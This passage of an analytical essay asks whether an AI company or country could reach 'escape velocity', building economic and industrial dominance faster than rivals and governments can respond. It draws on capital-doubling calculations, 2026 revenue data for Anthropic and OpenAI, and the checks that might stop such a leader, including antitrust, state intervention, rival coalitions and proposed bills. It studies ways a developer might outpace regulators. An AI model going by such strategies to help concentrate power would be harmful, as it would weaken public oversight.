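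It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, so even a company spending $1 trillion a year could not simply buy it. It would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and their value doubled every month, it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

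after nine months. The deadline matters because a rival may by then have automated its own research and obtained a similar number of chips.

The table shows how quickly the machines would have to double for the company to reach $400 trillion in time, assuming nobody else's capital grows.

| Starting capital | Doubling time needed with a 3-month lead | With a 9-month lead | With a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
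| $100 billion | 8 days | 23 days | 2 months |
| $1 trillion | 11 days | 32 days | 2.8 months |
| $10 trillion | 17 days | 51 days | 4.5 months |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI can do everything people can. At that rate, $1 trillion of capital would take 8.6 years to pass $400 trillion. That starting sum is enormous, but AI companies now make commitments on that scale. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Nearly all of that is for computing, though, which doesn't itself build more physical capital.

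Davidson at first thought this plausible but unlikely. He now considers it more plausible, though he would still bet against it. He had originally used the doubling time just after AI reaches human level, but the company would keep its lead while its software improved far beyond that level, and much better AI might design machines that copy themselves much faster.

### Why a country might do it instead

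A country starts with far more physical capital than a company. Davidson's main argument about countries is that AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output, the rest have 40%, and the two groups don't trade with each other. By the time the larger group's output has grown 18-fold, the smaller group's has grown only 2.7-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.5x to 10x.

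Trade makes this difficult for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and grow faster with the remaining three quarters. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world this way. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with the industrial revolution, when Britain's share rose eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

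Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a split that reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still have the same share of the total, and might accept the loss if its economy was doubling every year. A company could hardly cut off trade, since it would lose its suppliers, customers and probably its electricity.

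For countries, Davidson finds diffusion (the spread of the leader's methods to others) the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI would be most valuable if it could direct them, for example by showing workers in a German factory how to build a new robot. The robots would then be in Germany, and the factories that build the next ones might be there too. If several AI companies competed for the German firm's business, the firm could keep most of the profit.

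Davidson expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company is better coordinated. But the company only has this advantage if it has a monopoly, because otherwise a factory can buy its AI from a competitor.

### Revenue in 2026

No AI company is close to this scale, but Anthropic and OpenAI are growing very fast. Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the two companies' combined run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then grew 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion.

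| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic divided by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion | 0.4x |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | 1.6x |
| October 2026, each company's own accounting | $81 billion | $50 billion | 1.6x |
| October 2026, Anthropic's accounting for both | $81 billion | $70 billion | 1.2x |

The last two rows differ because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Changing the accounting method removes most of Anthropic's lead.

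According to a calculation by You and Bye, AI revenue would match today's world economy in about six years if it kept growing tenfold every two years. They call this extrapolation very naive, but it shows that growth must either slow within a few years or transform the economy.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* treats this growth as an early sign that one company could come to dominate. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects revenue on the scale of a trillion dollars, possibly within one to two years. The essay's central idea is "escape velocity", which a company reaches if its power grows enough to sustain itself before threatened rivals and governments can recognise the danger and act together. On this view, growing from $10 billion to tens of trillions in four years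 would be much more dangerous than doing it in ten or more.

Anthropic's growth has slowed since those five months. Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but rose only about 25% in the three months to the end of October. It would pass $1 trillion in less than eight months at the earlier pace, but would take almost three years at the later one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and returned to an operating loss. The company also warns in the filing for its stock-market listing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*.

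Anthropic's spending plans depend on continued growth. EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which is more than its current run rate. If growth stopped, the contracts meant to secure its lead could become a burden.

### What revenue says about capability

People now pay almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models, according to You and Bye. This revenue shows that customers find the models useful. So far, customers have spent more as models have improved, so AI companies are not yet in the position of farmers, whose success made food so cheap that farming shrank as a share of the economy.

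But revenue is a poor measure of the gap between two companies' models. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that the two companies have equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Anthropic has higher revenue. Anthropic's revenue was less than half of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 and passed it within months. The gap in capability between their models was never large enough in those months to explain such a large change.

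You and Bye suggest that Anthropic's growth came partly from coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. A model that has just passed such a threshold can bring in many times more revenue than one just below it. Growth may slow once most potential customers have adopted the model, as happened to OpenAI. Its revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, but only threefold in 2024. Growth could speed up again if AI passes another threshold, such as being able to do most office work.

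Revenue also leaves out AI that a company uses only internally. A developer that used its best model only for research might have a large lead in capability and earn nothing from that model. Another could earn more simply because it had more chips to serve customers. Revenue growth is better evidence of how much compute a company will be able to afford than of how capable its AI is.

### What could stop a leader

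Antitrust law is probably too slow to stop a lead that lasts only months. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not order remedies until September 2025. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double about 16 times in that period. A monopoly is also legal in the United States if a company gains it by making a better product. Regulators can act sooner when a company tries to buy a competitor or supplier, because they can ask a court to block the purchase. They might stop an AI company from buying a chipmaker this way, but they couldn't stop it from ordering more chips.

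A government could take control much faster. Davidson expects governments to have strong national-security reasons to intervene against a company building up so much industry, since it could use that industry to make weapons. Factories and power plants are also easy to find and hard to move. An AI company would be most exposed to intervention while it was turning its lead in software into a lead in physical output.

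A government may be more willing to act if it has an alternative supplier. The escape-velocity essay cites Anthropic's success in recent disputes with the American government as a sign that a leading AI company has great bargaining power. An equally good model from OpenAI would reduce that power. A government could also make a lead larger. To stay ahead of China, for example, it could give the leading company access to other companies' chips.

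Rivals could reduce the lead by pooling their compute. If a company had ten times as much compute as each of four rivals, pooling would cut its lead to 2.5x, and a hundredfold lead would fall to 25x. The rivals could also share their best model and their research, although they might take months to agree on terms.

The same essay argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon did well while they moved faster than their enemies could unite, and lost once their expansion slowed. It describes a price war that Meta began, and large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, as the start of a similar reaction. Lower prices would reduce the revenue that pays for the leader's compute. Neither move is a real alliance yet, because the companies have not combined their chips.

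Three bills in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would give the government more power over the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

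If these bills delayed a model's release, the company could still be free to use it internally while its customers and rivals waited. A limit on how fast capabilities grow could instead hold back the leader itself. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and at the current pace time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. If every developer kept to the same limit, followers could catch up while the leader waited, but a developer that refused to join could overtake them all.

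OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then get further ahead while staying within the limit. It could also run as many agents as it could afford, so such a limit would make a lead in compute more valuable.
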